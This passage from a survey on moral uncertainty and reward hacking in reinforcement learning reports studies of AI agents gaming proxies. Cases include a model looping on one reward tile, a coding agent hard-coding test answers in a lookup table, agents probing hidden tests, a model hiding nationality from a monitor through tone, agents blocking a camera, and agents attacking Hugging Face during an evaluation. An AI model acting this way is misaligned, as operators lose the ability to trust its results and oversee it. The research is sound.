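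If X is 5, switching gains 4 on the utilitarian scale and loses 1 on the deontological one. The agent switches unless its credence in deontology is above 0.8. But a designer could just as well have set the deontological penalty to −10, since multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change its ranking of the actions. The agent would then not switch if its credence in deontology were above 0.29.

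### Giving each theory a vote

Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns to actions. This suggests a vote among theories. A reasonable voting scheme should never choose an action if every theory ranks another one higher, and adding an option that is not chosen should leave the decision unchanged. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem showing that a deterministic scheme can guarantee both only if a single theory determines every choice.

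In their first scheme, Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory, and every theory starts an episode with the same budget. At each step, each network casts votes of any size for or against each action. The agent multiplies the votes by the credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. The program deducts the size of the votes from the theory's budget, and a network that has used up its theory's budget cannot vote for the rest of the episode. The networks train against one another, each to maximise its own theory's total choiceworthiness, so a network can learn to save votes for decisions with more at stake.

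Variance voting has no budgets and leaves no room for tactics. The agent computes the votes directly from each theory's values and picks the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s)]/σᵢ

Here Qᵢ(s,a) is the expected total choiceworthiness, under theory i, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the compromise policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how much Qᵢ varies between actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Changing the deontological penalty from −1 to −10 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so it has no effect.

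### The trolley tests

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both schemes on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

| Test | Desired behaviour | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person on the side track, X on the main track | Switch more readily as X grows | Failed with one decision, improved with two | Succeeded |
| Extra option of pushing a large man onto the track | Sometimes choose a compromise | Failed in standard training | Succeeded |
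| Extra "doomsday" option that both theories reject | Ignore the extra option | Succeeded | Failed |

In the first test, each network faced only one decision, so it gained nothing by saving votes and used its whole budget. The theory with the higher credence therefore won whether X was 2 or 10. When a second trolley problem of unknown size followed, the networks saved some votes and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

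In the second test, pushing the man harms one person, switching harms two and doing nothing harms X. Pushing, switching and doing nothing score −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. Switching is an obvious compromise when X is large, but Nash voting always chose the stronger theory's top-scoring action. Networks trained without information about which theory they would face sometimes switched.

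A simplified calculation shows how variance voting takes account of the stakes. Suppose the agent makes one decision per episode and X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. Then σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. When X is 5, the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.57. When X is 10, it switches if that credence is above 0.37. But if X were 5 in every episode, the two theories' votes would always be equally strong and the theory with the higher credence would win, as under Nash voting.

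The doomsday option scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never takes it, but including it raises σ to about 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. With X at 5, the credence in utilitarianism that the agent needs before it switches the trolley rises from 0.57 to 0.89. The agent may therefore let the trolley hit five people because of an option it would never choose under either theory. Deleting such options works in this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this fix to harder cases.

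Another test shows why Qᵢ has to assume that the agent will follow the compromise policy. The agent can push the man only after lying to his guard. Standard learning methods assume that each theory will also control the next step, so utilitarianism voted strongly for the lie and then often lost the vote on pushing. The agent then lied without pushing the man, which satisfied neither theory. Both voting schemes avoided this mistake.

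These tests show the schemes' faults clearly but provide little evidence of how the schemes would perform in realistic settings. Each result comes from a single training run, and Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable policy.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) question whether an agent should use the same credences in moral theories everywhere. They note that consequentialist judgements assume the agent can predict what an action will do, which it often cannot. When context affects how the agent combines the theories, it can choose one action even though another is better under every theory. They explain this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

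An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose actions A and B score 10 and 9 under consequentialism, and 2 and 1 under deontology. Because A's effects are hard to predict, consequentialism gets a weight of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and deontology gets the remaining weight. The totals are 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 for A and 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 for B, so B has the higher total even though A scores higher under both theories.

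### Looking back from every outcome

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis et al., 2025) presents a method for planning with several moral theories without assigning them credences or converting their evaluations to a common unit. Its multi-moral MDP has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, a fixed number of steps, and a set of moral theories in place of a single reward. Each theory has its own way of evaluating outcomes. Under utilitarianism, a policy is evaluated by averaging numerical values, whereas under an absolute ban on stealing, all that matters is whether the policy has any chance of breaking the ban. Stakeholders rank the theories, giving two the same rank if they are unsure which matters more.

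When theories of equal rank disagree, the agent uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by Sven Ove Hansson. The decision maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible given what was known at the time. For example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company can defend choosing the research even if it fails, because the risk was worth taking, but if it makes the beauty product, it has to regret missing the chance to save lives.

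In the formal version, a theory faults an outcome of policy A if two conditions hold for some rival policy B. B could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standard, and B also looked better in advance. The non-acceptability of a policy is the probability that it leads to an outcome the theory faults, added up over all theories:

N(π) = Σₘ P(theory m faults the outcome of π)

The agent picks the policy with the lowest total. A higher-ranked theory that prefers a policy blocks any lower-ranked theory from faulting it.

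### The lost insulin

Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. He could instead take insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If he does, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

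Kolker and colleagues give each death a utility of −10. The expected utility of stealing is

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

and that of waiting is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Utilitarianism therefore recommends stealing, and the absolute ban recommends waiting.

| | Wait | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Hal survives | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expected utility | −8.4 | −5 |
| Breaks the ban on stealing | No | Yes |
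| Probability that utilitarianism faults the outcome | 0.84 | 0 |
| Probability that the ban faults the outcome | 0 | 1 |
| Non-acceptability | 0.84 | 1 |

If Hal waits and dies, there is a utilitarian objection to his decision, because stealing offered better odds and might have saved him. If he waits and lives, there is no such objection, because no better outcome was possible. Stealing violates the ban whatever the outcome. When the two theories are ranked equally, the method recommends waiting, which scores 0.84 against 1 for stealing (lower is better). (The paper's formula counts every attacking argument separately, which would give stealing a score of 3, but the paper's stated values count each theory once.) If utilitarianism ranks higher, the method recommends stealing.

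The recommendation to wait depends heavily on how the method scores options. Waiting would still score 0.84 if each death had a utility of −1,000, because the method records which outcome is better but not by how much. Also, under an absolute ban, every outcome that follows from breaking the ban can count against the action, while under utilitarianism only the bad outcomes can. This gives the ban an unintended advantage when the two theories have equal rank.

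The planner finds the candidate policies by searching forward from the starting state. For each state and time, it keeps a list of vectors, with one component for each moral standard. It works backwards from later steps to update these vectors, discards any that another vector dominates, and expands only the states that the surviving policies might reach. When the values stop changing, it lists every possible course of events under each remaining policy and calculates non-acceptability. It excludes randomised policies, partly because Kolker and colleagues think chance may have no place in ethical decisions.

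They tested the planner on a longer version of the case, with 200 minutes until the delivery and a 0.6 chance that Hal dies in every ten-minute step without insulin. Given two equally ranked theories, one counting only Hal's welfare and the other only Carla's, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the absolute ban raised this to 0.237, but the planner still chose stealing. The increase of 0.128 equals 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4, the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest on the way. The ban probably had so little effect because Hal usually died before he could steal.

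The planner solved each version in less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation required to grow exponentially, because a policy can lead to exponentially many sequences of events. They recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Learning priorities from people

Another way to deal with the missing unit is to ask people how they would trade one norm against another. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, do this once their system has learned a reward function from each expert's demonstrations. The system shows a person two courses of behaviour, asks which is better and uses the answers to learn a weight for each reward. If w is the list of weights and r(τ) is the list of total rewards for behaviour τ, the probability that the person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

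P(τ₁ preferred) = exp(w·r(τ₁))/[exp(w·r(τ₁)) + exp(w·r(τ₂))]

where w·r is the weighted sum. Suppose the two behaviours earn (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the system considers the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) equally likely. The person would prefer the first behaviour with probability 0.80 under the first set of weights and 0.40 under the second. If they do prefer it, the probability of the first set rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The system trains the agent on the average weights and chooses the questions that it expects to rule out the most possibilities.

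In one test, an agent had to guide six lost people to safety and spend as much time as possible using a fire extinguisher. After 25 questions, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. An earlier method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps there. However, that method did not have the demonstrations or the ready-made reward for firefighting. In a larger test with deliveries, people to help and tiles to clean, the system matched most of the priorities the researchers specified.

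A program answered all the questions. People are less consistent, and when 10 per cent of the answers were random, the match with the intended priorities became much worse. The agent also broke more vases when deliveries had a high weight, because the delivery reward ignored vases and only the experts' demonstrations showed that vases mattered. The method can find how one person weighs norms against each other, but that weighting may be morally wrong, and other people may weigh the norms differently.

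### When behaviour counts as moral

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what conditions an agent must meet for its behaviour to be called moral. Their main condition is that the agent has a moral reward function separate from its task reward. An action is then morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises the moral reward. They also want to allow for several kinds of moral reason, since an act can be good in one respect and bad in another. They favour systems that can explain a verdict by citing those reasons, because saying that an action maximised the reward doesn't explain why it was right.

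Knoks and Slavkovik apply these conditions to three earlier systems. Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) taught Pac-Man to avoid eating ghosts by learning a reward from demonstrations, but that reward mixes game points with moral penalties, so it gives no basis for calling a policy moral. The same objection applies to a delivery vehicle trained on its task reward minus a penalty for injuries. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) did use a separate moral reward, in a deliberately absurd problem where an agent is unsure whether it ought to bake people a cake or kill them, and learns to ask first. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this policy counts as sensible because it has the highest expected reward, and that the example implies killing people would be right if the answer were to kill them.

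The ranked values of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do better, because each value has its own reward. But a fixed ranking makes one kind of reason outweigh another in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, yet in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. The rankings used by Kolker and colleagues have the same weakness, though their method can at least show which outcomes conflict with which theory. Knoks and Slavkovik do not treat their criterion as decisive. It is also a poor measure of safety, since a vehicle that never hurts anyone could fail it.

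### Extreme theories, credences and tactics

A common objection to acting under moral uncertainty is that a theory almost nobody believes can determine what an agent does. If an agent has a credence of 0.001 in a theory that scores some harmless action at −1,000,000, that score lowers the action's expected choiceworthiness by 1,000. A defender can reply that even a small chance of doing something monstrous is a good reason to hesitate, but this reply is weakened because the score has no meaning on the other theories' scales.

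Variance voting removes the advantage of large numbers, but a theory can still gain influence by being indifferent in most situations. If a theory with a credence of 1 per cent is indifferent in all but one of 10,000 equally common situations, its σ is so small that its vote in that one situation is about as strong as all the other theories' votes combined. This may be fair, since the theory has no influence the rest of the time. Choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, is more dangerous. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent that favours shutting down the internet forever. After 1,000 random choices, there is a 63 per cent chance that the agent has done so.

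Another objection is that someone must set the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman leave this to the designer or to a survey of the people affected. They can train an agent on many sets of credences, so that changing them later requires no retraining. A survey measures how popular a theory is, which is poor evidence that it is true. A survey makes more sense as a way to give people a fair say over a machine that affects them. A designer who builds in a single theory faces the same objection, because this in effect gives the theory a credence of 1.

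The result can also depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose credences of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism determine the size of each theory's budget, and a vote is the square root of what a theory spends. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer divides deontology into two versions that agree about the case, their combined vote is 2√0.2 = 0.89, and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence. Kolker and colleagues' method does not prevent this. In the two-hour insulin case, adding a second copy of utilitarianism raises the non-acceptability of waiting to 1.68, and the method recommends stealing.

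When voting extends over time, a theory's network under Nash voting might also steer the agent into situations where a rival theory has a lot to lose, so that the rival uses up its budget and cannot influence later decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman raise this possibility but do not test for it. They suggest borrowing methods that encourage cooperation between competing agents. Variance voting prevents this tactic because it has no budgets, but the doomsday test shows that anyone who controls the list of options could weaken a theory's vote by adding a catastrophe that the theory strongly opposes.

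## Rewards that are exploited

A proxy reward is the reward that someone writes down or a system learns, as opposed to what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended aim. For example, a delivery vehicle rewarded for each recorded delivery can score well by leaving parcels at the wrong door, if the operator's system still records them as delivered. A limit on injuries would not prevent this.

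### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition applies whether or not a learning algorithm would ever make that change, because nobody can reliably predict the path training will take.

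In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen leaves out something the owner values, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy pays 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores 1, though they are worth 2.5 and 3 to the owner.

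### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The three-route example shows how demanding the definition is. Suppose the designer wants the delivery reward minus 20 per injury, which makes the fast, middle and slow routes worth 8, 5 and 4. The proxy leaves out injuries, so it values them at 10, 6 and 4. Both rewards rank the three routes in the same order, but they can disagree once the vehicle is allowed to randomise. A policy that takes the fast route three times in ten and the slow one otherwise is worth more than the middle route under the intended reward (5.2 against 5) but less under the proxy (5.8 against 6).

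| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast 30%, slow 70% | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Always middle | 6 | 5 |

Switching from the mixture to the middle route raises the proxy and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable after all.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is a linear function of the discounted frequencies x(s,a), so the expected return for each reward increases in one fixed direction across the space of achievable frequencies. If the two directions differ, a small step from any point inside that space can raise one return and lower the other.

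A designer cannot avoid this result by considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. The proof relies only on being able to adjust every action probability slightly, which both sets still allow.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. Suppose the vehicle must always take the same route, and the true values are 8 for the fast route and 5 and 4 for the other two. A proxy that assigns 10 to the fast route and 4 to each of the others is unhackable, because it treats the other two routes as equal but reverses no preference. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy exists for any finite list, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. The corrected condition is that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. This excludes lists of only two policies, whose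 frequencies always lie on one line. A reward that distinguishes two policies must prefer one, so a second reward that distinguishes them either agrees with the first completely or reverses it.

The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer may not have found it. If the true penalty is 100 per injury, the routes are worth 0, 1 and 4, and the delivery reward ranks them in reverse order even when the vehicle cannot randomise.

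Learned models of the environment have the same weakness as learned rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Suppose a model predicts that the fast route injures someone on 1 per cent of trips, when the true rate is 10 per cent. With a penalty of 100 per injury, the planner calculates a value of 9 for the fast route and 4 for the slow one, while the true values are 0 and 4. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, and that restricting it to a finite set doesn't guarantee that they are avoided. It also derives a planning horizon within which reversals above a chosen size cannot occur.

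### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too broad. It counts a policy that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward as evidence of hackability, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. It also treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a catastrophic one. A proxy that meets the definition may never lead to hacking in practice.

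Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The test uses a reference policy, such as present human practice, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose human drivers take the fast route on 1 per cent of trips, the middle route on 9 per cent and the slow route on 90 per cent. With a true penalty of 20 per injury, their true reward averages 4.13 per trip. An agent that maximises the delivery reward always takes the fast route and earns a true reward of 8, so the delivery reward is not hackable under this test, although it is under the strict definition.

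The looser test is closer to what an operator cares about, but its result depends on how good the reference policy is. Under the strict test, a designer can't make a reward safe just by keeping it narrow. A reward for delivering parcels, for example, is almost certainly hackable if it is a proxy for everything people value. Skalse and colleagues suggest constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative, though the constraint can also rely on a proxy. If a vehicle must limit recorded injuries, injuries that nobody reports don't count towards the limit.

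### From a racing boat to language models

In the best-known early case, described by OpenAI in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. In 2022 Pan and colleagues studied the problem systematically by deliberately writing faulty proxy rewards. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of Pan and colleagues' nine settings. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so good results early in training are weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

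*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) repeats this kind of test with language models. It uses the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small puzzles that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In five of them, the program records both an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward that reflects what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao converted the grids to text and ran four models, all released in 2025, for 100 episodes each. The table gives the average observed score and then the average hidden score for four of the five puzzles. It omits the fifth, which tests for side effects.

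| Puzzle | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

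In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the punishment. All four models took the shortcut, and their observed scores were well above their hidden scores. They took it whether or not the supervisor was present, which suggests that they ignored the supervision rather than exploited its absence. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make every plant appear watered, and three of the four models had higher observed than hidden scores.

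Boat Race is a small version of the 2016 case. A boat earns a reward for crossing arrow tiles around a circuit in the right direction, and the hidden score measures its progress around the track. GPT-5-mini stepped onto one arrow, collected the reward, stepped back and repeated this until the episode ended. At one point it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao found GPT-5-mini's loop by examining its moves. The scores alone would not have revealed it, because the model's hidden score was slightly higher than its observed one.

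A good hidden score can also be misleading. Safe Interruptibility has a tile that may switch the agent off, and an agent passes if it does not try to avoid this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum, because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. After the interruption, it concluded that it had picked the object up. A model that understood the tile might have behaved differently.

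### Did the models know what to do?

The prompts gave the models only the grid, their own symbol and the available actions, so a model might have failed to complete laps simply because it didn't know it should. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

The paper concludes that a missing goal is not the main explanation, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without an instruction stating the goal. But that instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so the missing goal remains a serious objection. The comparison also mixes the effect of knowing the goal with a difference in ability. Giving the goal to GPT-5-mini, the model used in the loop, would have been a more informative test. Allowing GPT-5-mini more computation raised its hidden score from 12.7 to 21.2, which suggests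 that poor reasoning accounts for part of its result. The untrained models' scores are therefore better evidence that a proxy can hide failure than that the models deliberately exploited the proxy.

### Training on the proxy

The training experiments are less open to this objection because an algorithm rewarded the models directly for their observed score. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on every puzzle and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward.

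Training opened a gap between the observed and hidden scores. In Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned the back-and-forth loop and reached an observed score of about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0, compared with a maximum of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the two smallest models improved their observed score while their hidden score stayed near 0. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters reached an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25. The larger models therefore had higher hidden scores in that puzzle, but the gap remained. The researchers lacked the resources to train the largest model to convergence on these two puzzles, so its final behaviour is uncertain.

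They say this happened because the models were too competent at the start. The training algorithm runs four attempts from the same position and reinforces those that beat the group's average. A model that can read the grid goes straight for the nearest reward, and if none of the four attempts completes a lap, the algorithm has no lap to reinforce. If one attempt in a thousand completed a lap, for example, about 0.4 per cent of groups would contain one. By the time such a group appeared, training might have made the loop even more likely.

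This also explains why the obvious fixes failed. Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, because the model cannot get credit for a step it never takes. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two did not help either. A small bonus for varied behaviour had no useful effect in either puzzle, and a larger one turned the model's output into nonsense.

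Training could work well when the observed reward matched the aim. All four model sizes learned to solve a puzzle in which a lava field changes position. In another puzzle, the smaller models headed for the water, which kills the agent, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. The agent lost 1 point per step, so dying quickly scored higher than searching for a long time without finding the goal.

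### Longer tasks leave more room

A longer task gives an agent more ways to depart from the designer's aim, and the designer can check only some of them. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that must work together, and one with 100 features has 4,950. If the designer writes one test per feature, the number of tests grows tenfold while the number of pairs that could fail grows more than a hundredfold. The agent's early actions can also interfere with the evidence that someone later uses to judge the result.

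Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this in 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system. AI coding agents could see tests for each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, without adding any requirement, and the measure of reward hacking was

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. In tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The gap near the top of the range grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, but length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

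One case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search software kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. That choice fits the definition of Skalse and colleagues, since it raised the proxy and lowered the true result.

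Most gaps had a more ordinary cause. In a database task, one agent wrote separate code for each kind of query, passed every visible test and failed 65 per cent of the hidden ones because the pieces could not work together. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but say that it was not deliberate. It fits the formal definition less clearly, because an unfinished program can improve on both sets of tests and still leave a gap between them. Adding tests of combined features reduced the gap in the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap in the compiler task by 25 points.

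In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate attempts to cheat. They gave 13 combinations of language model and coding software 20 tasks with time limits of two to ten hours, and ran each combination five times per task. In 13.8 per cent of the 1,300 runs, the agent appeared to try to cheat, for example by probing the hidden tests or reading a solution file. In 10.2 per cent, it submitted work that contained a clear way around the test. Among the models with the most runs, the rate of such submissions ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.5.

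None of the attempted exploits that the researchers identified earned any reward. They had searched each task for loopholes beforehand, restricted what agents could reach and checked submissions in several ways, so the result shows that careful defences can stop many exploits. Others may have succeeded undetected, because the researchers used a language model to look for traces in the record of each run, and an exploit that left no trace would have counted as honest work. They therefore call their rates lower bounds. Because all the tasks were long, the study can't show whether agents cheat more as tasks get longer.

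Exploits can reach beyond the test itself. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 while taking part in a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

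### Short-sighted agents with a far-sighted overseer

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward, which works only for exploits they notice. Training an agent against a monitor can teach it to hide its exploits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method that does not depend on detection, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

Instead of the whole return, a MONA agent maximises

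r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. In effect the discount factor is 0, which gives an effective horizon of one step, so the agent gains nothing now by preparing an exploit that pays off later. All its foresight has to come from the overseer.

A MONA agent driving the delivery vehicle would ignore the loss of the operator's licence a year later unless the overseer marked down risky trips today. Potential-based shaping rewards cancel out over an episode, but a MONA agent doesn't look ahead to the later terms that cancel the earlier ones, so the overseer's approval can change what it does.

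Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three settings. One is a grid in which an agent should push a single box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it gains reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, as long as this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

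In another experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but higher on good tests it had not seen. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, so the size of the gain may differ in normal use.

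In the remaining test, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its own summary. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh teacher than for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

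Approval must depend on whether a plan seems good in advance, not on how it turns out. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model that read the summary, the agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and the exploit returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the main contrast in the camera grid and begins to test approval that a system learns from data.

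MONA reduces an agent's capability because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a blunder. An agent with a poor overseer loses more capability. In the camera grid, an agent with noisy approval had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but one that looked too far ahead blocked the camera. The designer therefore had a limited range of horizons that were both safe and useful.

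The method also does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. An agent may still try to persuade its overseer that a bad action is a good one. In January 2025, eighteen months before the attack on Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to reserve MONA for much more capable ones.

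### Staying close to known behaviour

Exploits are often things that nobody does in ordinary practice, so a designer can penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy. The agent then maximises

J_proxy(π) − β D(π, π_ref)

where D measures how far its action probabilities differ from those of the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a single decision, the best policy is

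π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)

The table applies this to the delivery vehicle, with the human drivers described earlier as the reference and a reward for deliveries alone.

| Policy | Takes the fast route | Delivery reward per trip | Expected injuries per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1% | 4.24 | 5.5 |
| β = 10 | 2% | 4.32 | 7 |
| β = 2 | 15% | 5.26 | 24 |
| β = 1 | 72% | 8.56 | 78 |

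A strong penalty for departing from the human drivers' behavior keeps injuries close to the human level but eliminates nearly all of the extra reward, while a weak penalty lets the agent return to the fast route. The penalty discourages useful departures as well as harmful ones, and if the drivers already behave badly, it keeps the agent close to that behavior.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, show that a weak penalty may do little to prevent reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a deliberate loophole. All runs included such a penalty, with β = 0.001. In the standard run, the proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps, and the reward measured without the loophole had fallen to 0 by the end of two passes through the data.

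Their own method restricts how the model's parameters change instead of restricting its behaviour directly. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies in those directions. After two passes, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53, and its highest value during training was slightly above that of the standard run, so there was no apparent loss of capability in this test. Allowing fewer directions delayed hacking for longer but left the model less freedom to learn. The method needs clean examples, and the evidence so far is a preliminary workshop paper on one small model. The method may also only delay hacking, since the versions that allowed more directions stayed free of it for about 200 steps.

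### Discounting uncertain rewards

If exploits tend to occur where the proxy is unreliable, an agent could give less weight to rewards it has reason to doubt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward's weight as two kinds of disagreement increase. Disagreement between several trained value estimates is a sign of inexperience, and disagreement between human annotators about an action's reward suggests that the aim itself is unclear. This discount is separate from the discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of delayed rewards.

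Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds than nine other methods, and competitive performance where the reward was correct. The three annotators were simulated, so the experiments do not show how the method handles the ways real people disagree.

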